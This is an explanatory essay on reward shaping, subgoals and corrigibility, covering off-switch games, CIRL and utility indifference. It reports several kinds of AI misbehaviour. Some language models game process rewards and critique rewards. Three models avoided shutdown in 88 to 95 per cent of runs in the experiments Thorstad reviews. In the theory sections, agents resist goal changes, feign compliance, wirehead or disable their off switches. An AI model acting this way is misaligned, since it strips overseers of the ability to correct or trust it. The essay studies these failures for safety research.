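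Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that every state in which a task can end must have a potential of zero, including states where a time limit cuts the task short. Otherwise the last step doesn't cancel the shaping reward the agent received earlier. Without discounting, a robot that ended its shift with the key in hand would keep the full 10. On a day when the cupboard is probably open, that would raise the key's value from −5 to +5.

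### A first guess at a value

Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that the potential works more like an initial belief than a value that belongs to the key itself. An agent that receives the shaping reward makes the same updates as one that receives only the task's own reward but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates. Giving the key a potential of 10 therefore amounts to telling the robot, before it has any experience, that having the key is probably worth 10 more than not having it. The robot will correct the figure if it is wrong, much as Yudkowsky's causal AI would correct what its programmers had told it about curiosity. The technician's plain bonus of 30, however, applies whatever the robot learns.

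The best potential would be V\* itself. With Φ = V\*, every correct move earns exactly zero and every mistake earns less, so the agent can recognize a good move immediately. A designer who knew V\* would have no need to train the agent, but a rough estimate can help. In one of their experiments, Ng and colleagues used an agent that had to collect four flags in order before going to a goal. They estimated the value of a state from the number of flags already collected, n, and the number of steps the whole journey should take, t:

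Φ = −(4.5 − n) / 5 × t

If the journey should take 50 steps, each flag raises the potential by 10, which makes every flag a subgoal with its own reward, in the safe form.

The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but not that the agent will find it. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent the perfect potential, V\*, on a grid of 25 by 25 squares. The agent learned fast when its estimates all started at 0, but when they all started at 1 or at −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. If the starting estimates are too high, even a correct move scores worse than expected, so the agent keeps trying other moves. Estimates that are too low make the first poor move it tries look better than all the untried ones, so the agent repeats it. Adding a suitable constant to the potential of every state except the final ones can correct both problems.

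Lo and colleagues had a similar difficulty with an agent based on a neural network. Some of its shaping rewards were ten times as large as the task's own rewards, and it settled on a poor policy. Either multiplying the shaping rewards by 0.1 or clipping them to the range from −1 to 1 solved the problem. Clipped rewards are generally no longer differences of potentials, though, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

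### Subtasks with their own rewards

A designer can also turn a subgoal into a separate task that the agent learns to perform and then uses as a single step in larger plans. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a skill an option, which consists of a policy and a rule for when to stop. "Fetch the key" could be an option that stops when the robot has the key.

The agent needs a reward to learn the skill, and the obvious choice, rewarding every way of finishing the subtask equally, can lead to a longer route overall. Dietterich describes a robot that has to leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room. Each move carries a penalty of 1. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. If the subtask "leave the room" treats both doors as equally good, the robot learns to use the nearer door. Starting three moves from the lower door and five from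 the upper one, it takes nine moves to reach the goal, although the route through the upper door takes only seven.

Dietterich calls a policy like this recursively optimal, because each subtask has the best policy for its own reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the highest total reward of all the policies that the hierarchy allows. The robot's policy is not hierarchically optimal, because the hierarchy also allows it to use the upper door, which would earn more total reward. The advantage of recursive optimality is that a subtask's policy doesn't depend on what the robot will do next, so the robot can reuse it elsewhere.

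In the example, rewards of −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower one would remove the conflict. These are the values of the two doorways according to the Bellman equation, so the subtask's reward is right when it equals the value passed back from the parent goal. The designer usually has to guess this value. Dietterich's practice was to give 0 for ending a subtask in a desired state and a fixed penalty, such as −100, for ending it anywhere else. This can still go wrong if the subtask for the second room counts leaving the room as success, because the robot may go back through the nearest door, enter again and repeat this forever.

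Dietterich also keeps the subtask's extra reward out of the rest of the agent's calculations. The learning method stores two estimates for each subtask. One includes the extra reward, and the agent uses it only to choose actions within the subtask. The other counts only the task's real rewards, and the agent uses it in the parent task's calculations to avoid double counting.

Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead keep the main reward inside the subtask. The agent goes on earning and losing what it would in the main task, and when it stops it receives:

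estimated value of the state + (w̄ − w) × x

Here x measures how strongly the state has a feature such as "in the hallway", w is what the feature currently adds to the state's estimated value, and w̄ is one of the highest levels w reaches over time. For the robot, the key is worth 60 when delivery is worth 100, and 25 when delivery is worth 50. It would practise fetching the key as if the key were worth 60, so that it has the skill ready when the key is valuable. When it plans, it decides whether to use the skill based only on the main reward.

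Sutton and colleagues tested the idea on a grid with two rooms and a hallway between them. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, but each step in one area of the first room gave a reward of −1. An agent rewarded only for reaching the hallway in few steps learned to walk straight through the penalized area. When the main reward was included and the bonus, w̄, was set at 1, the agent learned to go around it. Planning with this second skill was much faster, while planning with the first was slower than planning with single moves. When w̄ was 100, the bonus outweighed the penalties and the agent again took the shortest path. In a larger grid with four rooms and unreliable movements, planning with skills that respected the main reward was again the fastest, though planning with single moves eventually reached a slightly higher estimated value.

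### A lava pool on the usual route

Subgoals can also carry news through the agent's values faster. Lo and colleagues give the agent a small set of subgoals and apply a version of the Bellman equation to them alone:

v(g) = max over nearby g′ of [r(g, g′) + Γ(g, g′) × v(g′)]

The reward the agent expects on the way from subgoal g to subgoal g′ is r(g, g′). Γ(g, g′) is the probability of getting there, discounted for the time it takes. In the example of the robot four moves from the ward, if the states four moves and one move away are subgoals, Γ from the farther to the nearer is 0.9³ = 0.729. Once the nearer state's value has fallen to 50, a single calculation lowers the farther state's value to 36.5, so the change reaches the farther state after two updates instead of four. The agent then estimates the value of ordinary states from the subgoals near them and uses these estimates as potentials.

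To see how the choice of subgoals matters, Lo and colleagues trained an agent to take the shorter of two paths through four rooms. They then put a pool of lava on that path. An ordinary step cost 1 and a step in the lava cost 20, so the agent should have switched to the other path. They compared four sets of subgoals, with 200 runs of 100 attempts for each:

| Subgoals | How the lower value spread | Switch to the other path |
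|---|---|---|
| None near the goal | Stayed in one room | Slow, with the smallest change |
| On the old path only | Quickly, but into rooms it should not have affected | Slow |
| On the other path only | Slowly | Fast |
| On both paths | Quickly, and mainly along the old path | Fast |

The agent could lower the value of one path without lowering the value of the other when both had subgoals. When only the old path had subgoals, the agent's simplified map contained no other route, so learning that the old path was worse than expected lowered the agent's value estimates almost everywhere.

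The quick switch by the agent with subgoals only on the other path is harder to explain, because information about the lava spread slowly. The agent probably switched quickly because its subgoal values already favoured that path before there was any lava. In a separate test without lava, the same subgoals led the agent to settle on the other path even though it was slightly longer. The theorem guarantees that the shorter path was still optimal, but the agent did not explore enough to discover this.

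### Milestones for language-model agents

Language models that work through long tasks, such as finding and ordering something on a website, often get a reward only if they complete the whole task. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied a common training method in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*. The method compares several attempts at the same task and gives every action in an attempt the same credit. In simulated household tasks, between 39 and 47 per cent of attempts reached at least one milestone, such as picking up the right object, but failed the task and so earned no reward. When the model took the same action in the same state in different attempts, the action sometimes received credit in one attempt and blame in another. At the peak, this happened to more than 40 per cent of such actions.

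The BEACON method uses milestones to split each attempt into parts, and rewards the actions leading up to each milestone. An action five steps before a milestone gets 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent, of the full milestone reward. BEACON also compares the actions in each part only with those of other attempts that reached the same milestone, so a later mistake doesn't count against a good start. On the longest household tasks, a small model succeeded 92.9 per cent of the time with BEACON, compared with 53.5 per cent with the common method and 79.5 per cent with the best alternative. The share of attempts that the model could learn from rose from 23.7 to 82.0 per cent.

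BEACON's milestone rewards are not differences of potentials, and there is a good reason to depart from that safe form. Lo and colleagues point out that potential-based rewards do little for learning methods that use the total reward of an entire attempt. When the rewards are added up, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. Attempts at the same task start from the same state, so the potential-based rewards would add the same amount to each total and leave comparisons between attempts unchanged. A designer who wants a failed attempt that reached three milestones to rank above one that reached none has to use a reward that the theorem doesn't cover.

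Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) stay closer to the theorem in *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*. They found that getting stuck midway accounted for 42 to 49 per cent of failures on web tasks. Their system, MiRA, uses one language model to propose subgoals and trains another to estimate progress towards them on a scale from 0 to 1. It then rewards each increase in estimated progress. With this training, a model's success rate on a set of web tasks rose from 6.4 to 43.0 per cent. The best earlier open model had reached 38.8 per cent, so much of the improvement may come from reinforcement learning in general.

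MiRA's reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the γ, and Wang, Gooding and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore loses the guarantee. If the designer of the hospital robot left out γ, the robot would earn 10 for picking up the key and lose only 9, after discounting, for dropping it one step later, so it would gain 1 each time it did this. MiRA limits the danger by giving the progress reward a moderate weight, and larger weights lowered the success rate. The subgoals were also imperfect signs of success. About one in five attempts that completed every subgoal still failed the task, and about 40 per cent of successful attempts missed at least one subgoal.

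Other researchers have let language models write the rewards. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a one-time bonus can change which course of action an agent prefers. If the robot got 10 for its first pickup and nothing afterwards, it would have no reason to keep dropping the key and picking it up again, but it would still fetch a key worth −5. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) recommends having the model supply a potential instead, or else justifying the riskier form of reward. Mistakes in a potential do less lasting damage. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the optimal policy stays the same even if the potential is wrong or changes during training, as long as it is zero in every final state.

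Without that protection, language models have also found ways to earn rewards without doing the task better. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models rewarded for the share of correct steps in their solutions. Some raised that share by splitting simple operations into many tiny steps. Under a different scoring rule, others put the whole solution into a single step, which earned full marks if it was correct. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model rewarded for writing good critiques began to repeat the same critique. Its reward for critiques rose while its reward for reaching the right verdict fell.

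Some designers now give intermediate steps little or no positive reward. *HIPIF* (2026) only subtracts reward, and only for steps that the environment shows to be clear errors, such as a subgoal that is impossible in the current situation, so an agent can't accumulate reward from intermediate steps. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for the software around a language model, proves a version of the theorem for tasks of fixed length but sets every potential to zero in its experiments, so the controller learns from the final result alone.

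## The view that final goals are estimates of something outside the agent

A robot that learns from rewards can find out that a potential was misleading by checking it against the reward for the task, but it has nothing to check the task reward against. If the hospital set the value of delivery at 100 and forgot that patients need sleep, the robot will make noisy trips through the ward at three in the morning and count each one as a success. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could correct this kind of mistake too. In a design with "external reference semantics", the agent treats its final goal as a hypothesis about something outside itself. The robot would then revise the value it gives to delivery much as it revises its beliefs about the cupboard.

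### Three ways to represent an aim

An agent that is certain of its final goals has a reason to protect them. Suppose it has three, and its programmers want to delete one. If it lets them, its future self will work towards only two of its current goals, so it refuses. Subgoals don't cause this problem, because the agent expects to do better by dropping a subgoal that no longer serves its parent goal.

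Adding a higher goal of keeping the programmers satisfied with the goal system is a flawed repair, because the AI could meet that goal by changing the programmers. In a dialogue by Yudkowsky, an AI with this goal offers to rewire its programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction.

Yudkowsky's own repair depends on how the agent represents what it is trying to achieve. The hospital robot could represent its aim as:

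- whatever its memory holds under "what the ward needs"
- fast delivery of medicines
- what the ward actually needs, which is probably fast delivery of medicines

A robot that pursues whatever goal is stored in its memory can succeed by editing that memory. If it replaces "fast delivery" with "standing still", it can stand still and score perfectly. This failure, in which the agent substitutes the indicator of success for success itself, is called wireheading.

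If a robot's goal is the fixed description "fast delivery", it won't make that edit, because a future in which it stands still contains no fast deliveries. But it will also resist a nurse's correction to deliver slowly and quietly, because that future fails by its present description too, whatever the nurse says.

Only the robot that aims at what the ward actually needs avoids both problems. Editing its memory would not change the ward's needs, any more than storing "the sky is green" would change the sky. The nurse's correction is evidence about those needs, so the robot has a reason to take it into account.

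### Acting on an uncertain goal

An agent that treats its final goals as estimates is uncertain both about whether a plan fits its description of the goal and about whether that description is right. In Yudkowsky's example, both chances are 90 per cent, so the plan has at least a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent chance of achieving the real goal. (The chance could be higher, since a plan might achieve the real goal by luck when the description is wrong.) Doubt about the description usually doesn't change which plan the agent prefers. It lowers a rival plan's chance from 60 to 54 per cent, for example, so the first plan still ranks higher.

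The agent learns about the real goal partly from what its programmers say. Yudkowsky imagines 100,000 possible worlds. In 90,000 of them some action X is Friendly, and in 10,000 it is not. The programmers usually speak up and are seldom wrong:

| What the programmers say | Worlds where X is Friendly | Worlds where it is not | Chance that X is Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X is Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
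| "X is unFriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

One sentence from a programmer raises the AI's belief that X is bad from 10 per cent to 99.9 per cent. Silence slightly lowers that belief, because programmers are more likely to comment on something bad.

These figures assume that the AI trusts its programmers, and a young AI trusts them mainly because they told it to. Yudkowsky accepts this circularity but points out that it limits how much the AI can trust them. If the AI learns enough about human nature to assign a 0.2 per cent chance that its programmers overstate everything, nothing they say can raise its confidence above 99.8 per cent. Catching them in a deliberate lie would be much worse than catching them in an error, since people who lied about the goal might also have lied about how to detect lies.

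Uncertainty about the goal matters most when the agent can reduce it. Suppose the goal is either X or Y and the agent can't tell which. It has a 90 per cent chance of choosing correctly if it asks the programmers and a 50 per cent chance if it doesn't. Asking is therefore desirable whichever goal is the real one. It is desirable because the agent is uncertain, not because of a rule to obey the programmers or any particular description of the goal.

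### Why a probability is not a strength

A designer might try to get the same behaviour by giving the agent several goals with adjustable strengths. Yudkowsky warns that calling a strength a "probability" does not make it one. The hospital robot can show the difference. Suppose it can make its night deliveries fast or quiet, but not both. One version of the robot is 60 per cent confident that the ward needs speed and 40 per cent confident that it needs quiet, and meeting the real need is worth 100. Another version simply values speed at 60 and quiet at 40. (Giving the real need the same 100 under both hypotheses is an assumption about how to compare them.)

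If neither robot can learn anything more, both will choose speed, for an expected utility of 60. Now a nurse comes by who is right about the ward's needs 90 per cent of the time. Asking the nurse uses up 10 units of utility, and afterwards the robot will do what the nurse says:

- With probabilities, asking has an expected utility of 90 − 10 = 80, so it is worth 20.
- With strengths, the robot expects to hear "speed" with a probability of 0.58 and "quiet" with a probability of 0.42. By its present strengths, asking has an expected utility of 0.58 × 60 + 0.42 × 40 − 10 = 41.6, so it is worth −18.4.

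The robot with strengths would avoid the nurse even if asking were free, because the conversation might turn it into a robot that works for the wrong thing. For the robot with probabilities, the nurse's answer is evidence about a fact. The agent has to regard the answer as caused by that fact, or the answer itself becomes the target. (Even then it may try to steer what it learns, a problem that Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, examines.)

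### A game in which only the human knows the reward

Fifteen years after Yudkowsky's proposal, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave a similar idea a mathematical form. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from their behavior. A robot that simply adopted the goals it inferred would watch people drink coffee in the morning and conclude that it wanted coffee itself. In the cooperative version, a human and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter, θ, which the human knows and the robot has to infer. If θ implies that the human wants coffee, the robot's goal is for the human to have it.

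Because the reward is shared, the human has a reason to teach the robot. In one example, the human makes two office supplies, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49 and the robot starts by considering every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Acting alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02. If the robot assumes the human chose them for their immediate value, it learns only that θ is below 0.5, so it estimates θ at 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot concludes that the human values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human's items are worth 0.02 less but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

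Finding the best strategies takes a lot of computation because the robot has to plan over its possible future beliefs. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced this computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a later system, AssistanceZero, as the first approach that scales. AssistanceZero assisted people in the building game Minecraft, where there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

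### The off-switch game

Any agent with a goal has some reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve much while off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would nevertheless leave its off switch alone. A robot considering an action can disable the switch and act, turn itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off.

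Suppose the hospital robot plans to take a short cut through intensive care. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that this would be worth 40 to the hospital and a 20 per cent chance that it would be harmful, with a value of −60. The nurse on duty knows which is true.

| The robot's choice | Short cut is good (0.8) | Short cut is harmful (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the switch and go | 40 | −60 | 20 |
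| Turn itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tell the nurse and wait | 40 | 0 | 32 |

Waiting is worth 12 more than going because the nurse would prevent an expected harm of 0.2 × 60 = 12. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The switch is valuable because the nurse's decision gives the robot information about the action. A random power cut would give it none, so the robot would have good reason to guard against one.

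Real nurses make mistakes. If this one judges correctly with probability r, waiting has an expected utility of 32r − 12(1 − r), which exceeds 20 only if r is above about 0.73. If the robot is instead 98 per cent confident in its short cut, going is worth 38, and waiting is better only if the nurse is right more than 97 per cent of the time. A robot with no doubt will wait only for a nurse who is never wrong. This is sometimes the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

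Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Making it more uncertain than that gives it a stronger reason to wait but lowers the value it produces, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### When the prior is wrong

The results depend on the robot's prior, the probabilities it assigns before it has any evidence, and on how it interprets θ. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built a small game to show what a programming error can do. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is always worth 1. Since θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one game out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, so the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the human recommends. The robot therefore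 loses 50 in 5 per cent of all games, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The other games can contribute at most 1.9, because none is worth more than 2, so the average is negative however well the human plays.

An off switch that the robot may ignore makes no difference. The faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from stopping, and a command to stop can't change this because no value of θ it considers makes stopping better. If the designer hard-wires the robot to stop on command, the human can order the safe action and switch off any robot that disobeys. The average result is then 0.9, because nine cases out of ten earn 1 and the other earns 0. The advantage disappears if the faulty robot can find a way to avoid the switch. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system contains serious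 errors.

An agent can also stop deferring to people once it has learned enough about the correct goal. *Fully updated deference*, an essay on LessWrong, considers an AI that is unsure which of three utility functions is the right one. Suppose the hospital robot considers three accounts of the ward's needs equally likely. Acting on one of them now is worth 100 if it is correct and 0 if not, or about 33 on average. If the staff switch the robot off and do the work themselves, the result is worth 60, which is better than acting now. But the robot can achieve nearly 100 if it avoids the switch, watches the staff until it knows which account is correct, and then acts on that account. A robot that foresees this has a reason to resist being switched off while it is still uncertain.

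Vendrov's *Updated Deference Is Not a Strong Argument Against the Utility Uncertainty Approach to Alignment* argues that the example leaves the true utility function off the robot's list. If one of the three accounts is correct, the robot that stays on achieves 100 by the ward's own standard, and the ward loses nothing. If none of them is correct, the problem is with the robot's prior.

That diagnosis seems right, but it doesn't solve the problem with the off switch, which people want mainly for cases in which the prior is wrong. In a comment on Vendrov's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano says that designers who make an agent uncertain about utility still face the hard part, which is writing down a learning procedure that would reach the right answer given unlimited data. He also reports that Stuart Russell, a co-author of the two 2016 papers, thinks cognitive science may keep up with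 AI well enough to provide a good prior at each stage. Christiano finds this plausible mainly as a short-term stopgap, or if AI does much of the cognitive science.

### Recent work on when agents defer

Much of the later work asks what the human has to know and how the robot should interpret what the human does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. In their example, an AI has code for deleting files. The AI can see whether the code is old or new, and only the user can see whether the computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of the operating system. All four combinations are equally likely:

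| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user should say no on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and yes on version 2.0, where it is +2, for an expected payoff of 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the expected payoff is 1.75. Even a helpful AI with a perfectly rational user should therefore sometimes act without asking. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the user more information makes an optimal AI defer less.

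In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a human reports preferences, and the robot uses a machine-learning model to estimate utilities from them. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If the human makes mistakes, the robot will leave the switch alone only if its model represents uncertainty, so a model that produces single confident predictions is dangerous. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) reaches the same conclusion using real learning models. Uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient because, as Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, an AI may not value learning, and one that does may still doubt that it will learn what people actually prefer.

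Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, traced one failure to how a robot interprets human actions. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks, and two blocks are already stacked. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A, but the robot gives A a probability of only 0.2. The person puts a block at the side. The robot interprets this as if the person were building alone. Someone building A alone would always make that move, and someone building B alone would make it half the time, so the robot's probability for A rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33. The robot still favours B and puts the last block on top. If the person had put the first block on top, the robot would have finished B. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of B, the person has no move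 that leads to A.

A robot reasons differently if it assumes the person is choosing moves in order to be understood. It infers that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top, which only fits B, so a block at the side must mean A. The person can then correct the robot from any starting belief that gives A some chance. Lazarski and Fisac prove this for games in which the informative move does not lower the human's reward, assuming the human is fully rational. This reasoning would not help with Carey's sign error, because there the robot understands the instruction but is wrong about its value.

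*The Veto Variable* (2026) says the robot's deference depends on well-calibrated uncertainty, a human whose interventions are rational enough to be informative, and the absence of any other source of the same information. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) replaces uncertainty about preferences with a small set of fixed safety utilities, so the agent's deference does not depend on what it has yet to learn. The designers must specify those utilities correctly in advance.

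### What the estimate is an estimate of

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the outside standard is a fixed reward parameter, θ, that the human knows. This assumption simplifies the problem, but people are often unsure what they want. In *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, Garcia (2024) proposes an agent that infers its designers' intentions without knowing its own utility function, but acknowledges that such an agent might do best by changing those intentions.

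Yudkowsky expected an AI to eventually ask how its programmers know what is Friendly. Suppose programmers tell a traffic-control AI, one vehicle at a time, to send each car to its destination at 40 miles per hour, and have not yet mentioned vehicle 4,145. The AI could guess 40 miles per hour because the instructions seem to follow a simple pattern. It could also reason that the programmers must have a general rule in mind, and treat that rule as better evidence than their separate statements. By looking for the causes of people's judgements, an AI might correct for its programmers' quirks. Yudkowsky's ideal was that any team that set out to build a Friendly AI would end up with the same one, although each would need to supply some correct initial content.

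In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) describes "Hume's dilemma", a difficulty for any attempt to learn a final goal. If an agent changes its final goal for a reason, the old goal must have failed some further standard, and that standard was the real final goal all along. If it changes the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent hasn't learned anything.

Yudkowsky and Hadfield-Menell et al. can accept the first half of the dilemma. Their agents have a fixed final goal of serving the outside standard, and learn only what that standard requires. This limits what the agents can correct. For example, a robot whose fixed aim is to do what the nurse wants can learn a great deal about the nurse, but it has no reason to accept that it should have been serving the patient.

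Petersen tries to avoid the dilemma by denying that final goals and means are sharply distinct. "Maximize paperclips" leaves open whether staples or clips too small to hold paper count, and settling such questions partly means working out what the goal is. On Petersen's account, the agent learns its final goal through this reasoning, and it can judge the answers by how well they cohere with its other goals and its beliefs. A goal that both requires and forbids clips shorter than 20 nanometres has to change, and so does a goal of making clips from a material that doesn't exist. Petersen argues that coherence is substantial enough to guide learning but too formal to be a goal itself.

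Petersen argues from this that a superintelligent AI might become ethical by reasoning well. Its plans have to cohere with those of its future selves. Because software can be copied and altered, the AI will find no sharp line between its future selves and its descendants, or between its past selves and its designers. It will therefore treat its designers' intentions as relevant to its own goal, and see that they did not intend paperclips nobody can use. The designers are connected to other people in the same way, so the AI ends up looking for coherence among everyone's goals, which Petersen considers close to what ethical reasoning is.

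The step from blurred boundaries to shared concern is the weakest. An AI could agree that nothing deep separates it from other agents and still sort them by how many paperclips they are likely to make. Coherence also leaves every belief and goal open to revision, so the nurse's word has no special authority. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent AI would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, and makes an exception for goals simple enough to program in full. An AI built to maximize the number of clips of an exact alloy, shape and size would have nothing left to learn about its goal, and so no need to reason about it.

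## The view that designers should be able to change final goals directly

An agent that treats its final goals as estimates accepts a correction only if its learning rule counts that correction as evidence. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an AI that aims to maximize people's inner satisfaction and is unsure what produces it. The AI would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Designers who have made a mistake like this need to be able to replace the goal itself, or at least switch the agent off, whatever the agent has learned. Soares and colleagues call an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates with such interventions. This cooperation is difficult to secure because an agent judges any new goal by the goals it already has.

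### The motive to resist

Suppose the hospital robot's final goal is fast delivery, and a technician plans to replace it with quiet delivery. Measured by its present goal, the robot expects a value of 60 if the goal stays the same and 5 if the technician changes it, since a quiet robot makes few fast deliveries. The robot would therefore give up any amount of value less than 55 to prevent the change.

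The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this argument in a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists having checkers added to its goals because it would then play less chess. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* had already treated such resistance as a design fault in 2001, describing an AI with a fixed goal as "too stable".

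Omohundro mentions exceptions, such as agents that drop part of a utility function to save storage and agents that adopt a desire for revenge to deter attackers. An agent may also accept a change if the alternative is worse. If the hospital would otherwise scrap the robot, leaving it with 0, the robot should accept the new goal and the 5 that comes with it. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* points out that such an agent would do even better by only pretending to change.

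Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the argument considers only one goal at a time. If the robot also valued acting as the staff wish, and blocking the technician lowered its score on that goal by 60, it would let the change go ahead. Thorstad is right that the argument needs a premise about all of an agent's goals and their weights, particularly if it is meant to show that agents would resist shutdown even when their actions were leading to catastrophe. But designers most need to change an agent's goals when they have specified them badly, and they may have specified "acting as the staff wish" badly too.

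The experiments that Thorstad reviews give mixed evidence. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the prompt included an instruction to comply, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. The models, which date from 2025, had instructions to finish the problems, so unclear instructions may explain much of the resistance.

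Penalizing resistance would not remove the robot's motive to resist. With a penalty of 100 for blocking the technician, the robot would not do anything that counts as blocking. But the robot would still lose 55 from the change, so it would have a reason to look for a way to prevent it that the designer's definition of "blocking" did not cover. Soares and colleagues, who would rather remove the motive, compare the penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread.

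### Making the agent indifferent

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines someone guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator. An AI that planned to turn against people would first try to get control of the detonator. It would have no reason to bother if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding. Armstrong's method achieves this without requiring the designer to understand the rest of the AI's utility function, u. Take an event X that may or may not set off the explosives. For every world w in which it does, the new utility is:

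v(w) = u(w) − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

E₁ is the set of worlds that share w's history up to X and in which the explosives go off. E₀ is the set of worlds with the same history in which they do not, and U is the average utility of a set. The subtraction and addition give both sets the same average utility. Armstrong proves that, until X happens, the agent makes the same decisions whatever the probability of an explosion. The event should be something like a quantum measurement, so that its probability stays constant.

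Soares and colleagues adapted the method to a shutdown button that people press. Arbital's *Utility indifference* states the problem for any switch from one utility function to another, which includes a change of goals. If a is what the agent does before anyone decides whether to make the change, its utility function becomes:

- U_old, if the change does not happen
- U_new + f(a), if it does

f(a) = E[U_old | no change; a] − E[U_new | change; a]

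Suppose the robot expects 60 by its old goal if nobody changes it, and 20 by its new goal if the technician does. The correction, f, is then 60 − 20 = 40. Other corrections would give the robot a motive to interfere:

| Correction | Value if the technician makes the change | Value if not | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 60 | Prevent the change |
| 40 | 60 | 60 | None |
| 60 | 80 | 60 | Cause the change |

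A robot with too large a correction might do damage to make the technician step in. With a correction of 40, the robot expects 60 whatever the probability of the change, so it will not give up anything to raise or lower that probability. After the change, it pursues quiet delivery normally, because adding 40 to every option does not affect their ranking.

The correction must change with the value the robot expects from carrying on. If the hospital gives the robot a busier ward and that value rises to 90, the correction must rise to 70. As Carey notes, it also matters when the agent computes the correction. Suppose that stopping at the technician's office takes time worth 3, so a robot that has stopped there can expect only 57 from then on. If the correction is based on that 57, the robot will still avoid the office whenever a detour reduces its expected value by less than 3. The correction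 should be based on the 60 that the robot could have expected by avoiding the office.

Unlike the deference in the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, indifference does not depend on the robot having any doubt about its goal.

### Where indifference fails

Soares and colleagues set five conditions for a utility function that combines a normal goal with a shutdown goal. It should:

- make the agent shut down when someone presses the button
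- give it no motive to prevent the press
- give it no motive to cause the press
- lead it to build other agents only if they obey the button too
- otherwise have it pursue its normal goal

Indifference meets the first condition. It also removes any reason for the agent to give anything up to change the chance of a press, but this isn't enough to meet the next two conditions, because until the press the agent acts exactly as it would if it were certain that nobody would ever press the button. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) describes the method in these terms, and the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that designs based on indifference are in a certain sense equivalent to designs based on "ignorance", in which the agent treats shutdown as impossible.

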